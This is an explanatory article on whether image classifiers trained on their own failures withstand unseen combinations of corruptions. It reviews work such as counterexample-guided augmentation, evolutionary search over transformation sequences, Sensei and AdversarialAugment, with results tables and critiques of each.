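# Training image classifiers on their own failures, and whether it protects against unseen combined corruptions

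## Corruptions, attacks, and four ways a test can be unseen

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "tabby cat". Engineers train it on labelled photographs, most of them sharp and well lit. In use, it also receives pictures taken with cheap lenses, in bad weather or at night, and its error rate rises, often steeply.

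Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a school bus, even when the picture is slightly out of focus or taken at dusk, but mislabels it when it is both blurred and dark. An engineer who discovers this can make more dark, blurred pictures, add them to the training set with their correct labels, and train the classifier again. Does a classifier trained on its own failures also withstand combinations of distortions that were never in its training set?

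Pictures like the school bus are fairly common. In *Dirty Pixels*, Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2017) took 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 categories, ran them through a simulation of a phone camera, and tested Inception-v4, a leading classifier of the time, on the results. It labelled 80.2% of the clean photographs correctly. Blur from the edge of the lens reduced that to 67.6%, and dim light, which adds grainy sensor noise, reduced it to 63.6%. With both, accuracy fell to 37.7%, well below the 51% that adding the two losses would predict. If every photograph that the network gets wrong when clean also goes wrong when distorted, then at most 49% of photographs fail under either blur alone or dim light alone, while 62% fail under the two together. So at least 13 in every 100 photographs must, like the school bus, be labelled correctly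 under each distortion alone but wrongly under both.

Losses do not always combine this way. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) reports a small pilot on a single model that answers questions about text in pictures. Colour shift, glass blur and snow together did roughly additive damage (a degradation ratio of 0.93), while the ratio for elastic distortion, glass blur and pixelation was 1.45. A second distortion may do little further damage once the first has removed the fine detail.

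Cameras produce such mixtures for ordinary physical reasons. In low light, a photographer can lengthen the exposure and get motion blur, or shorten it and get noise. Goyal, Lalonde and colleagues (2022) describe this trade-off in *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions*. Mixtures can still be difficult for newer models. *SpaceDG* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, includes six mixtures modelled on real conditions, such as night capture and hazy long-range views, and reports that they substantially challenge its base model.

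### Average case and worst case

A corruption is a change to an image, such as blur, noise or fog, that leaves the correct label as it was and that nobody has chosen to fool a particular classifier. The natural measure is therefore an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as

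$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big].$$

This measure is the share of photographs $x$ from the data $D$ that still receive the correct label $y$ after a corruption $c$ is applied, averaged over the corruptions in the set $C$.

An adversarial attack is a change that someone optimises to make a particular classifier err, within a stated limit. The set $S$ of changes that the limit allows is the threat model. Here the measure is a worst case:

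$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

The term in braces is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, so a photograph scores only if no allowed change $\delta$ makes the classifier mislabel it. (Hendrycks and Dietterich write the minimum outside the probability. Taken literally, that would force the attacker to use the same change on every photograph, but attackers in this literature choose a change separately for each one.) Both quantities are forms of robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under a given attack or corruption.

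Average-case and worst-case scores can differ widely. If a classifier gets one in ten foggy versions of every photograph wrong, its average-case score is 90%, but its worst-case score is zero because the attacker always picks the version it gets wrong. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built attacks out of fog and snow and found a similar gap. Random fog and snow barely affected the classifiers, while optimised versions produced confident errors, even though the optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones.

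The standard test for corruptions is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images at five severities each. The types fall into four families: noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each test image has one corruption, plus slight JPEG damage because the files are lightly compressed. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these types because the test is meant to measure performance on new ones, though the types may no longer be new to current models.

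Attacks differ in what they change. An ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel value, but none by more than a fixed amount, commonly 8 steps on a scale of 255. An ℓ2 attack limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so it can alter a few pixels heavily if it leaves the rest nearly alone. Spatial attacks move pixels but keep their values. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) shifts pixels slightly along a smooth flow field, so that outlines bend a little. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel is barely noticeable but puts it at a large ℓ2 distance from the original, so a limit on changes to pixel values does not cover this kind of attack. A recolouring attack, introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), uses one function to remap every colour in the picture, for instance turning all the reds light red. Because the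 change is uniform, it can be larger before anyone notices it.

Standard training minimises the average error on the original images; papers call it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Data augmentation adds altered copies of those images. Adversarial training uses attacked images and regenerates them against the current network at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

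$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack. Starting from a photograph, the algorithm finds which way to change each pixel value to raise the loss, takes a small step that way, reduces any change that exceeds the limit to the maximum allowed, and repeats. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked picture. The old attack may no longer work after this adjustment, so the next training step begins with a new one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the resulting network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried.

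If the inner search finds the worst case, a low loss guarantees safety against everything in $S$, but not against anything outside it. For example, training a network against small pixel changes does not guarantee that it is safe against rotations.

### Counterexamples, combinations and unions

A counterexample is an image, found or synthesised, that the classifier gets wrong although its correct label is known. Someone normally has to supply that label. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) avoided hand-labelling by using a program to paste cars onto road backgrounds, so they knew where each car was. They also kept a table of what the failed pictures had in common. Such a table can reveal, in their example, that a model misses white cars driving away on forest roads.

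A failure mode is a describable kind of input on which the classifier errs systematically. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) expresses this condition as $e(S_{y,\text{attr}})\gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}})$, meaning that among pictures of class $y$, the error rate is much higher for those with the attribute than for those without it. One misclassified picture of a bus that is dark and blurred is a counterexample, but dark and blurred pictures form a failure mode only if the classifier does much worse on them as a group. Training on counterexamples helps to the extent that it reduces errors across the failure mode, so a network that only memorises the bus picture gains very little.

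Combinations and unions of distortions are easy to confuse. Both are built from components, each a single type of corruption or attack. A combination applies several components to the same image one after another, $A_n(\cdots A_2(A_1(x)))$. In a union, the attacker has several attack types available and picks the most harmful one for each image. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) defines robustness to a union by applying the worst-case measure to the union of the sets of allowed changes, $S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n$.

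Two attacks combined can produce images that neither can produce alone. Laidlaw and Feizi prove this for greyscale images, and an example with two pixels shows why. Suppose both pixels have the value 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. One attack can change any pixel by up to 0.03, and the other can brighten or darken the whole image by up to 10%. Darkening the image by 10% brings both pixels to 0.72, and the pixel attack can then lower one of them to 0.70. The pixel attack could not produce this image alone, because the change from 0.8 to 0.72 is larger than 0.03. The brightness attack could not either, because it cannot make equal pixels unequal.

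A combined attack could succeed simply because it does more total damage, so Tramèr and Boneh split a single budget between the attacks. An attacker who uses half the permitted noise gets half the permitted rotation. For linear classifiers, they prove that mixing two ℓp attacks (the family that includes ℓ∞ and ℓ2) this way gives the attacker no advantage over the union. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts does give an advantage under the conditions of their theorem, and they saw the same difference in neural networks trained on real pictures. Whether a combination is a separate problem therefore depends on its components.

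The order also matters. Blur smooths away noise that is already in the image, but noise added afterwards stays sharp. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) uses an algorithm to learn the most harmful order for a sequence of attacks. Compared with random ordering, the learned order raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

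### Four senses of "unseen"

Nearly every paper in this field reports results on something that was not in the classifier's training data, but "unseen" can describe at least four situations. Suppose a classifier's training images included some with defocus blur at severity 3 and others with Gaussian noise at severity 3, but none with both.

| What is new | Example of a test picture |
|---|---|
| The image | A different photograph, with defocus blur at severity 3 |
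| The strength | Defocus blur at severity 5 |
| The combination | Defocus blur, then Gaussian noise |
| The type | Fog |

The third row bears most directly on the school bus, and few tests have covered it. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) note in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* that most evaluations use single corruptions. They built a test in which six corruptions appear only one at a time in training, and 160 combinations of two to six of them appear at test time.

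The category in the last row is not sharply defined. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) found that training on moderate blur helped with severe blur, which is a new strength. Training on defocus blur also helped with camera shake, but only to a limited extent with blur along a straight line. The benchmark's categories do not settle whether this linear motion blur is a new type or a variant of an old one. *BIRD* (2025) trained on corruptions from ImageNet-C's main set and held out speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Speckle noise is only slightly new to a network that has trained on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.

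Work on attacks also uses the word "unforeseen" inconsistently. Kang and colleagues use it for an attack that the designer of the defence did not know about, which is close to a new type. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call an attacker unforeseen when the threat model at test time contains the whole training threat model and more. A slightly larger ℓ∞ limit meets that definition, although it is only a new strength. Two papers can therefore both report robustness to unforeseen attacks but measure quite different things.

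There are too many combinations of corruptions to train on all of them and leave none unseen. ImageNet-C's 15 types give 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs and 15 × 14 × 13 = 2,730 ordered triples. With five severities for each component, the pairs become 5,250 and the triples 341,250. Applying every one of those triples to each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would produce about 17 billion pictures, not counting combinations of four or more corruptions.

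The number of possible combinations grows further when each transformation can be applied at many strengths. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) used ten simple transformations, mostly of colour and contrast, at up to 30 intensity levels each, for a total of 211 options. With repeats allowed, these give 211³, or 9.4 million, sequences of three and about 418 billion sequences of five. Their classifier of handwritten digits withstood a large share of the sequences but failed badly on a few, so a small random sample could miss the sequences that cause these failures.

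### Overfitting to known attacks

A classifier overfits to known attacks when its robust accuracy is high on the attack types used in training and much lower on held-out types of comparable difficulty. If a classifier has 80% robust accuracy on its training attacks and 40% on held-out ones, it may have overfit, or the held-out attacks may simply be harder.

Some corruptions and attacks are harder than others, so researchers divide a model's results by a reference. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, an older network. For attacks, Kang and colleagues add up a model's accuracy at six strengths of an attack, divide by the sum of the best accuracies they could reach by training against that attack, and multiply by 100. A score of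 100 means the model does as well as models trained specifically against that attack.

Their figures show overfitting after this correction. When they raised the limit in ℓ∞ training from 4 to 32, the score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, while the average score on six attacks absent from training fell from 42.3 to 31.8. The six attacks were the same both times, so their difficulty cannot explain the drop. Lower accuracy on clean pictures accounts for only part of it, because clean accuracy fell by about a sixth, from 83.9% to 70.8%, while the score on the absent attacks fell by a quarter.

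Researchers hold three different views on what to train on instead. Dreossi and colleagues, and Volpi and Murino, hold that the most useful inputs to add are the ones the classifier currently fails on. Others hold that random variety does as well without any search. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), which combines randomly chosen alterations with stylised pictures, is a recent example of this approach. In the third view, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) argue in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* that no list of known attacks is enough, because a defender cannot know every threat model at training time.

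## Searching for the combinations a classifier fails on and training on them

A trained classifier already labels most altered pictures correctly, so training on them produces little loss and hardly changes the weights. If one combination of distortions in a thousand causes serious errors, random augmentation applies that combination to about one training picture in a thousand. A search can find it, and an engineer can then train on it as often as necessary. The case for targeting failures is therefore strongest when they are rare but severe.

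### Road scenes that come with their own labels

Dreossi and colleagues took the idea from program synthesis, where one piece of software generates a program, another searches for an input that breaks it, and that input becomes a new requirement. They replaced the program with a neural network called squeezeDet, a detector built for self-driving cars, which draws boxes around the cars in a picture instead of giving the picture one label.

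The generator builds a road scene from 14 settings: a background (from 35), up to three cars (from 36 models), the position of each car, and the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour of the whole picture. The detector draws boxes around the cars it finds, and the program compares them with the cars' known positions. Precision is the share of boxes that match a car, and recall is the share of cars that the detector finds. If either is below 75%, the program counts the picture as a counterexample, adds it to a pool of new training images, and records its settings as a row in the error table.

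For columns of the table with a natural order, such as position or brightness, Dreossi and colleagues computed the direction in which the failures are most spread out (the first principal component). For columns without an order, such as car model or type of road, they counted which values occur together most often. Among 500 counterexamples, the white car driving away on a forest road appeared 13 times.

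That is thin evidence of a failure mode, because the table holds only failures and doesn't include the white cars on forest roads that the detector found correctly. The analysis of ordered settings has the same weakness, since a setting may vary widely among the failures because it varies widely among all the scenes. The paper also contradicts itself about what a large value means. It describes a setting with a large value as one that hardly matters when explaining the method, but later takes a large value (0.74 for the first car's position) as a sign that the detector is sensitive to that setting.

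The table does help to produce more failures. Dreossi and colleagues restricted the generator to the cars and backgrounds that recurred in the table, among them a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a narrow bridge in a forest. In 10,000 tries it then produced 329 counterexamples, against 103 for uniform random sampling. But a Halton sequence, a standard way of spreading sample points evenly, produced 287 without any table. (The paper's timings favour random sampling, at 30 seconds per counterexample against 92 for Halton.)

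The detector began with 1,500 training scenes and scored above 98% for both precision and recall on ordinary test scenes. On a mixed set of counterexamples, it scored much lower:

| Training images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The original 1,500 | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Half of them cropped, flipped or blurred | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| With 750 counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
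| With 750 counterexamples from Halton sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| With 250 images chosen using the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

The 250 images chosen with the table did about as well as 750 random counterexamples, which is the study's best evidence for steering the search. The comparison with cropping, flipping and blurring is weaker because those operations alter old scenes, while every counterexample is a new scene, and new scenes might have helped whether or not the detector failed on them. A fairer control would add 750 new random scenes without checking whether the detector fails on them. This would take little extra computation, because at 103 failures per 10,000 tries, a random search for 750 counterexamples already renders roughly 73,000 correctly labelled scenes and discards 99% of them.

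Concentrating too heavily on failures also limited the improvement in recall. Dreossi and colleagues tried cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly shifts the sampling towards regions where it has found failures. Averaged over the test sets, training on the resulting images raised precision by 16.1 points but recall by only 6.2. Halton sampling raised precision by the same amount and recall by 14.6 points. They attribute the difference to the greater diversity of the Halton images.

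They also repeated the whole cycle. Finding enough counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They take the increasing search time as an informal sign that the detector was improving. Accuracy on ordinary scenes also rose slightly. But on the first round's test counterexamples, the best detector after two rounds had a precision of 86.5%, and the four detectors trained in the third round had between 71.1% and 83.8%. Their training data still included the earlier counterexamples.

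All of these tests use scenes from the same generator. In the terms of the earlier table, they include new pictures and many new exact combinations of car, road and lighting, but no new types of change.

### The worst sequence of transformations

Volpi and Murino search over changes to existing photographs, so they do not need a scene generator. Each of their 211 options is a transformation at a particular strength. Autocontrast, sharpness, brightness, colour, contrast and solarising (which inverts bright pixels) have 20 strengths each. There are 30 strengths for adding or removing each of red, green and blue, and one for conversion to grey. They call an ordered combination of $N$ options a tuple.

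The search looks for the tuple $T$ that leaves a classifier $f$ with the lowest accuracy on a set $D$ of labelled pictures:

$$\min_{T\in\mathbb{T}_N}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}\{f(T(x))=y\}.$$

Here $\mathbb{T}_N$ is the set of all tuples of length $N$. The minimum is taken outside the average, so the same tuple is applied to every picture. This makes the search weaker than an adversarial attack but better suited to finding failure modes, because a tuple scores well only if it makes the classifier fail on many pictures. The search needs only the classifier's predictions, not its weights.

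Random search tests randomly drawn combinations of image transformations and keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy. Volpi and Murino tried it on networks trained on MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. The networks labelled 99.3% of clean digits correctly, but the worst of 10,000 random three-transformation combinations reduced accuracy to 16.0% on average.

Evolutionary search reuses parts of the tuples that did the most harm. It starts with a population of random tuples and repeats three operations:

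- Selection draws parents from the population, each with a probability proportional to 1 divided by the accuracy it leaves.
- Crossover cuts two parents at the same random place and swaps the ends, which gives two children.
- Mutation replaces each transformation in each child with a random one, with a probability of 10%.

With 10 tuples and 99 generations, one run measures accuracy 1,000 times. The best of six runs lowered accuracy on the digits to an average of 12.2%, slightly below the worst result from 10,000 random draws. A typical run found a triple among the most harmful 0.1% after about 310 measurements, while random draws would need 1,000 on average.

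Volpi and Murino train the network using a list of tuples that starts with only "leave the picture unchanged". The network trains for a while, with a tuple drawn at random from the list applied to each training picture. The algorithm then searches for the tuple that most harms the current network's performance, adds it to the list, and resumes training. They ran 100 searches on both digits and CIFAR-10, so each list ended with about 100 tuples.

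Here is one round on an invented example. A vehicle classifier has trained only on unchanged pictures. There are six options, each at one strength: dark, bright, red (adds red), blue (adds blue), flat (lowers the contrast) and soft (lowers the sharpness). With $N=2$ there are 36 possible pairs. The search draws four at random and measures the accuracy that each leaves:

| Pair, in order of application | Accuracy | Chance of selection |
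|---|---|---|
| bright, red | 80% | 18% |
| dark, red | 50% | 29% |
| blue, soft | 40% | 36% |
| bright, flat | 80% | 18% |

Suppose selection pairs "dark, red" with "blue, soft", and then "blue, soft" with "bright, flat". Crossover swaps the second halves, so the first pair produces "dark, soft" and "blue, red", and the second produces "blue, flat" and "bright, soft". Mutation randomly changes "blue, red" to "blue, dark". The classifier's accuracy on the four children is 30% for "dark, soft", 60% for "blue, dark", 65% for "blue, flat" and 75% for "bright, soft". If the search stops there, it returns "dark, soft", and the list becomes "unchanged" and "dark, soft".

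About half of the training pictures are now dark and soft. After more training, accuracy on that pair might rise to 85%. The next search starts over on the improved network and might find that accuracy on "blue, soft" is 45%, so that pair becomes the third entry.

Crossover found "dark, soft" quickly because each half was already harmful in other combinations. If the harm depended on one exact pairing, swapping halves would work no better than drawing combinations at random.

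### Targeted against random augmentation

Volpi and Murino also trained networks with random augmentation, drawing a fresh tuple from the same set for each picture. These are their main comparisons with evolutionary search:

| Test | Standard training | Random augmentation | Evolutionary-search training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, worst tuple found by evolutionary search | 56.5% | 86.2% | 91.3% |
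| SVHN (networks trained on MNIST) | 36.5% | 39.5% | 48.9% |
| STL (networks trained on CIFAR-10) | 46.6% | 50.3% | 53.4% |
| CamVid street scenes, worst tuple found by evolutionary search | 31.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation accounts for most of the improvement, but the search removes more than a third of the remaining errors, cutting the error rate from 13.8% to 8.7%. Accuracy on clean images stays at 94.6%. The network also withstands far more tuples than the 100 or so on its list. The experiment draws sequences of five from 190 options, which gives about 248 billion possible tuples, so the worst tuple at test time was almost certainly not one the network had trained on. This is good evidence that training on a few bad combinations can protect against many others built from the same components.

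The CIFAR-10 comparison has two weaknesses. First, the random-augmentation networks trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), while the targeted ones trained for at least 500, five after each of 100 searches. Some of the targeted networks' advantage may come from the extra training. Second, accuracy on the "worst tuple found" is only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, because each evolutionary run tested about a thousand of the 248 billion sequences. A network can therefore look robust because its weak points are hard to find.

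The choice of search algorithm also matters. When Volpi and Murino trained on tuples found by random search, accuracy against evolutionary search was 86.7%, hardly better than with random augmentation. The five-point gain appears only when the same evolutionary algorithm finds both the training and test tuples. In every case, the test tuples are new combinations of transformations from the same set used in training.

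SVHN and STL are outside that set. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL contains photographs of mostly the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. They differ from the training data in lettering, backgrounds and framing, but they do not test a new corruption such as fog. The nine-point gain on SVHN is still the most persuasive result in the paper, because all the digit networks received the same million training updates, though the gain varied between runs with a spread of about five points. On USPS, a set of handwritten digits that differs from MNIST mainly in the shapes of the digits, targeted training scored 84.0% and random augmentation 83.2%. The gain seems to be largest where colour and background change most, and the transformations also change colour and background.

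Training on combinations found by search can have only a small advantage over random augmentation. In a segmentation task, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene, random augmentation raised the worst accuracy found from 31.1% to 81.1%, and evolutionary-search training added one more percentage point.

Later papers can make the method look better than these comparisons do. In *Adversarially Adaptive Normalization for Single Domain Generalization*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2021) list the random-search version at an average of 68.5% on four unfamiliar digit datasets, against 49.3% for standard training. The figures behind the 68.5% match Volpi and Murino's own to the decimal, so they are not a replication. The 49.3% comes from a weaker baseline than Volpi and Murino's standard networks, which average 56.1% on the same datasets. Fan and colleagues also leave out Volpi and Murino's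 random augmentation, which averages 64.5%. The random search beats that by four points, and the evolutionary search by nearly five. Fan and colleagues did run the search themselves in combination with a new way of rescaling the network's internal signals, and reached 70.1%.

Searching also takes computing time. For CIFAR-10, each evolutionary search during training tests 110 tuples on 2,000 pictures, or 220,000 extra classifications for every 250,000 training pictures. Classifying a picture takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it, so the search adds about 30% to the training computation, not counting the additional epochs.

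### Choosing the worst version of each picture

A combination that raises a classifier's error on average may do no harm on a particular photograph, so Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020) search separately for each training picture in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Their tool, Sensei, combines up to six operations: rotation, shifting, shearing, zoom, brightness and contrast. It keeps a small population of altered versions of every picture. At each epoch it creates new versions by crossover and mutation and trains on the one with the highest loss. The surviving versions are used to produce the next epoch's, so the search continues as the network changes.

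Their main rival was a much simpler method from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), which draws ten random versions of a picture and trains on the worst. That paper also explains why following gradients, the usual way to build an attack, works poorly for rotations and shifts: the loss rises and falls too irregularly as the picture turns. (The compositional attacks of Hsiung and colleagues do use gradients to tune the strength of each component.)

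Gao and colleagues count a picture as correct only if the network labels every tested version of it correctly. With all six operations, averaged over 13 networks, the results were:

| Training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5% |
| One random version per picture | 43.8% |
| Worst of ten random versions | 59.4% |
| Sensei, with a population of ten | 66.0% |

Sensei's results are probably the strongest evidence for targeting. It beat both alternatives on every network, and its lead over random augmentation grew from 14 points with three operations to 22 with six, as the argument from rare failures predicts. Taking the worst of ten random draws accounts for 70% of that 22-point lead, and the genetic search adds the remaining 6.6 points with the same number of extra classifications.

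The timing of the search matters too. Gao and colleagues also tried searching for failures once, after training, and then retraining for five epochs on the worst ones. This gave a robust accuracy of 43.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 70.7% when Sensei searched throughout training. The gap may partly reflect the short retraining, but a fixed set of failures also goes out of date as the network changes, which is why adversarial training regenerates its attacks at each step.

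A variant of Sensei skips pictures whose altered versions the network already handles with a very low loss. It cut average training time by 25% compared with the worst-of-ten method and was about three points more accurate. Developers interviewed for *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, an industrial case study, wanted augmentation that would not slow down training. In that study, too, genetic search beat two random methods.

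Gao and colleagues test their networks with the same operations they use in training, which is still common. *FuzzInsight* (2026), a study of fuzzing (testing software with large numbers of mutated inputs), retrains networks on the failures it finds and measures robustness on held-out images from the same fuzzing process. Such a test can show that a network has learnt more than the individual counterexamples, but not how it handles a distortion that the fuzzer never applies.

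A learned policy can replace the genetic algorithm. *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, at the computer-vision conference WACV, 2024) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). The agent divides a picture into square patches and measures how much distorting or restoring each patch would change the probability of the correct label. At each step it chooses a type of distortion, adds it to some patches and removes it from others. Its reward is the shift in probability away from the correct label, divided by the amount of distortion added. Because the agent can reverse a bad choice, it does not have to plan many steps ahead, and the computation needed for each decision grows only in proportion to the size of the picture.

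The resulting pictures also fool other networks. Inception-V3, which has a different design, was only about 12% accurate on CIFAR-10 pictures altered to fool ResNet-50, so the agent is not just exploiting quirks of ResNet-50. Sarkar and colleagues then retrained networks on such pictures and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. Averaged over three designs, accuracy fell by 8.8% under corruption, compared with 13.1% for networks trained with AugMix, a method that mixes random alterations.

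Those figures favour targeting, but the networks were trained on pictures with Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur, and CIFAR-10-C also contains noise and blur, so the test corruptions were similar to the training ones. By the definitions used here, the agent is also closer to an adversarial attacker than to a source of natural corruptions, since it tailors each picture to one classifier and can leave noise in only some patches.

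### Letting a person choose the group

An algorithm that minimises accuracy does not identify what the failures it finds have in common. In *VisMoDAI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) leave that judgement to a person. Their tool displays the failures of BLIP-2, a vision-language model that captions photographs, under 16 types of corruption at five severities. Charts show where the captions get worse and which kinds of content are affected, such as objects, colours or the relations between objects. The tool then groups pictures that look alike, receive similar captions and have similar captioning errors.

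In the main case study, an expert in robust learning chose snow at severity 4, where the share of wrong statements about relations had risen from 57.9% to 72.4%. One group of pictures showed mostly indoor rooms and street scenes, and in one of them the model had mistaken a bathtub for a sink. The expert selected 132 pictures from this group, and Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on snowy versions of them.

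They scored the new captions on 1,000 test pictures with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. The original model scored 1.042 under snow. Fine-tuning on the chosen pictures raised the score to 1.081, slightly above the 1.080 from fine-tuning on 4,000 snowy pictures. But 132 random pictures gave 1.078, about nine-tenths of the same improvement. The 132 pictures with the highest error rates gave 1.075, so picking the worst individual failures did no better on this measure than picking at random. A coherent group may be more useful than a collection of the worst failures, but differences of a few thousandths in a single comparison are too small to show that. The test also used the same snow at the same severity as the training.

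### When the search destroys the picture

Every search method that rewards classifier failure can also reward transformations that destroy the image's content. If a sequence of transformations turns a photograph of a school bus completely black, the classifier can only guess, so the search scores the sequence highly even though the image no longer has a correct label. Training on that image with its original label teaches the network to classify black images as school buses.

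Volpi and Murino acknowledge this problem. They write that a proper version of their search would require an ideal observer to give each picture the same label before and after the transformation. They left that constraint for later work and relied on mild transformations and short sequences instead. But the search may repeat a transformation, so limiting each step does not limit the combined effect. Their widest brightness setting goes down to 60% of the original, so three such steps leave 22% of the brightness, and five would leave 8%. Sensei is less prone to this because it applies each operation at most once and always starts from the original picture, though a 30-degree rotation can still change the meaning of some symbols.

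*DeepHunter* (2018), which presents a fuzzer for neural networks, describes a trade-off in how much to change an image. Small mutations seldom produce failures, while large ones produce more failures, of which more are meaningless. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) tested five programs that generate failing inputs on three classification tasks, and used 220 human assessors to judge the images. Automated checks accepted 84% of the images as valid, meaning that they still belonged to the task, and agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time. Some valid images no longer matched their original labels. If a program bends a handwritten 3 into a clear 8, the image is still a valid digit, but a classifier that answers "8" is correct. Several of these programs redraw images instead of applying corruptions, so the percentages do not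 carry over directly to blur or colour shifts.

Volpi and Murino's own results give some evidence that the transformed pictures still matched their labels. After targeted training, their digit networks labelled 97.7% of the pictures correctly under the worst triple that a new evolutionary search could find, which no network could do if the triples the search could reach had erased the digits. The figure of 91.3% on CIFAR-10 is similar evidence that most pictures there still matched their labels.

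Volpi and Murino's test of a ready-made face detector has no such safeguard, because they attacked the detector without retraining it. It found 87.8% of faces in the original pictures but only 17.4% after the worst sequence of five transformations. They noticed that it tended to fail when the nose or other features had faded or disappeared, so some of those pictures may no longer have shown a recognisable face.

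## Generating failing images with learned models

A search over a fixed list of transformations can only find failures that those transformations can cause. Ten operations on colour and contrast will never produce raindrops on a lens, whatever strengths and orders the search tries. Several research groups have therefore replaced the list with a generator, a neural network trained on example pictures to make or alter images. They search its outputs for pictures that the classifier gets wrong, hoping to find changes that nobody thought to list.

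Learned generators offer less control than programmed corruptions. A photograph of a bus still shows a bus after a program darkens it by 20%, but a generator might turn the bus into a lorry, which makes the training label wrong. Generators also leave traces, such as faint grids or smoothed textures, and a classifier can learn to handle those without getting any better at classifying real photographs.

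### Changing the weights of an image network

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdversarialAugment, or AdA, a method built from four networks that take in a picture and return a picture. Two compress a picture and rebuild it, one fills in missing parts, and one sharpens low-resolution pictures. AdA changes the network's weights instead of editing the photograph directly. Since the same weights process every part of the picture, a small change to them can shift the colours or soften the detail throughout.

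For a photograph $x$ with label $y$, AdA looks for the weight change $\delta$ that most increases the classifier's loss:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_i\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}\le\nu.$$

Here $c$ is the image network, $\phi$ is its weights, and $i$ indexes its layers. The constraint limits the change in each layer's weights to a fraction $\nu$ of their size; Calian and colleagues chose 1.5% for CIFAR-10. The search is the same as in ordinary adversarial training, except that it changes the image network's weights instead of the pixels. The classifier then trains on the resulting image with the original label.

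Without the limit, the search could set all the weights to zero and return a blank picture. AdA also computes the structural similarity (SSIM) between the clean and altered pictures, a score that is 1 when they are identical, and scales back any change that lowers it too far. But SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark, not what the picture shows, so the score could stay high even if a short extra stroke turned a 3 into an 8.

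In the main results, each ImageNet-C error is relative to AlexNet's, and lower is better in both columns. DeepAugment also distorts the weights of image networks, but at random, using hand-written operations.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | ImageNet-C relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29.4% | 82.4% |
| AdA alone (best version) | 15.5% | 75.0% |
| AugMix | 12.3% | 77.1% |
| DeepAugment | 11.9% | 73.0% |
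| AugMix and DeepAugment | 8.0% | 70.1% |
| All three | 7.8% | 62.9% |

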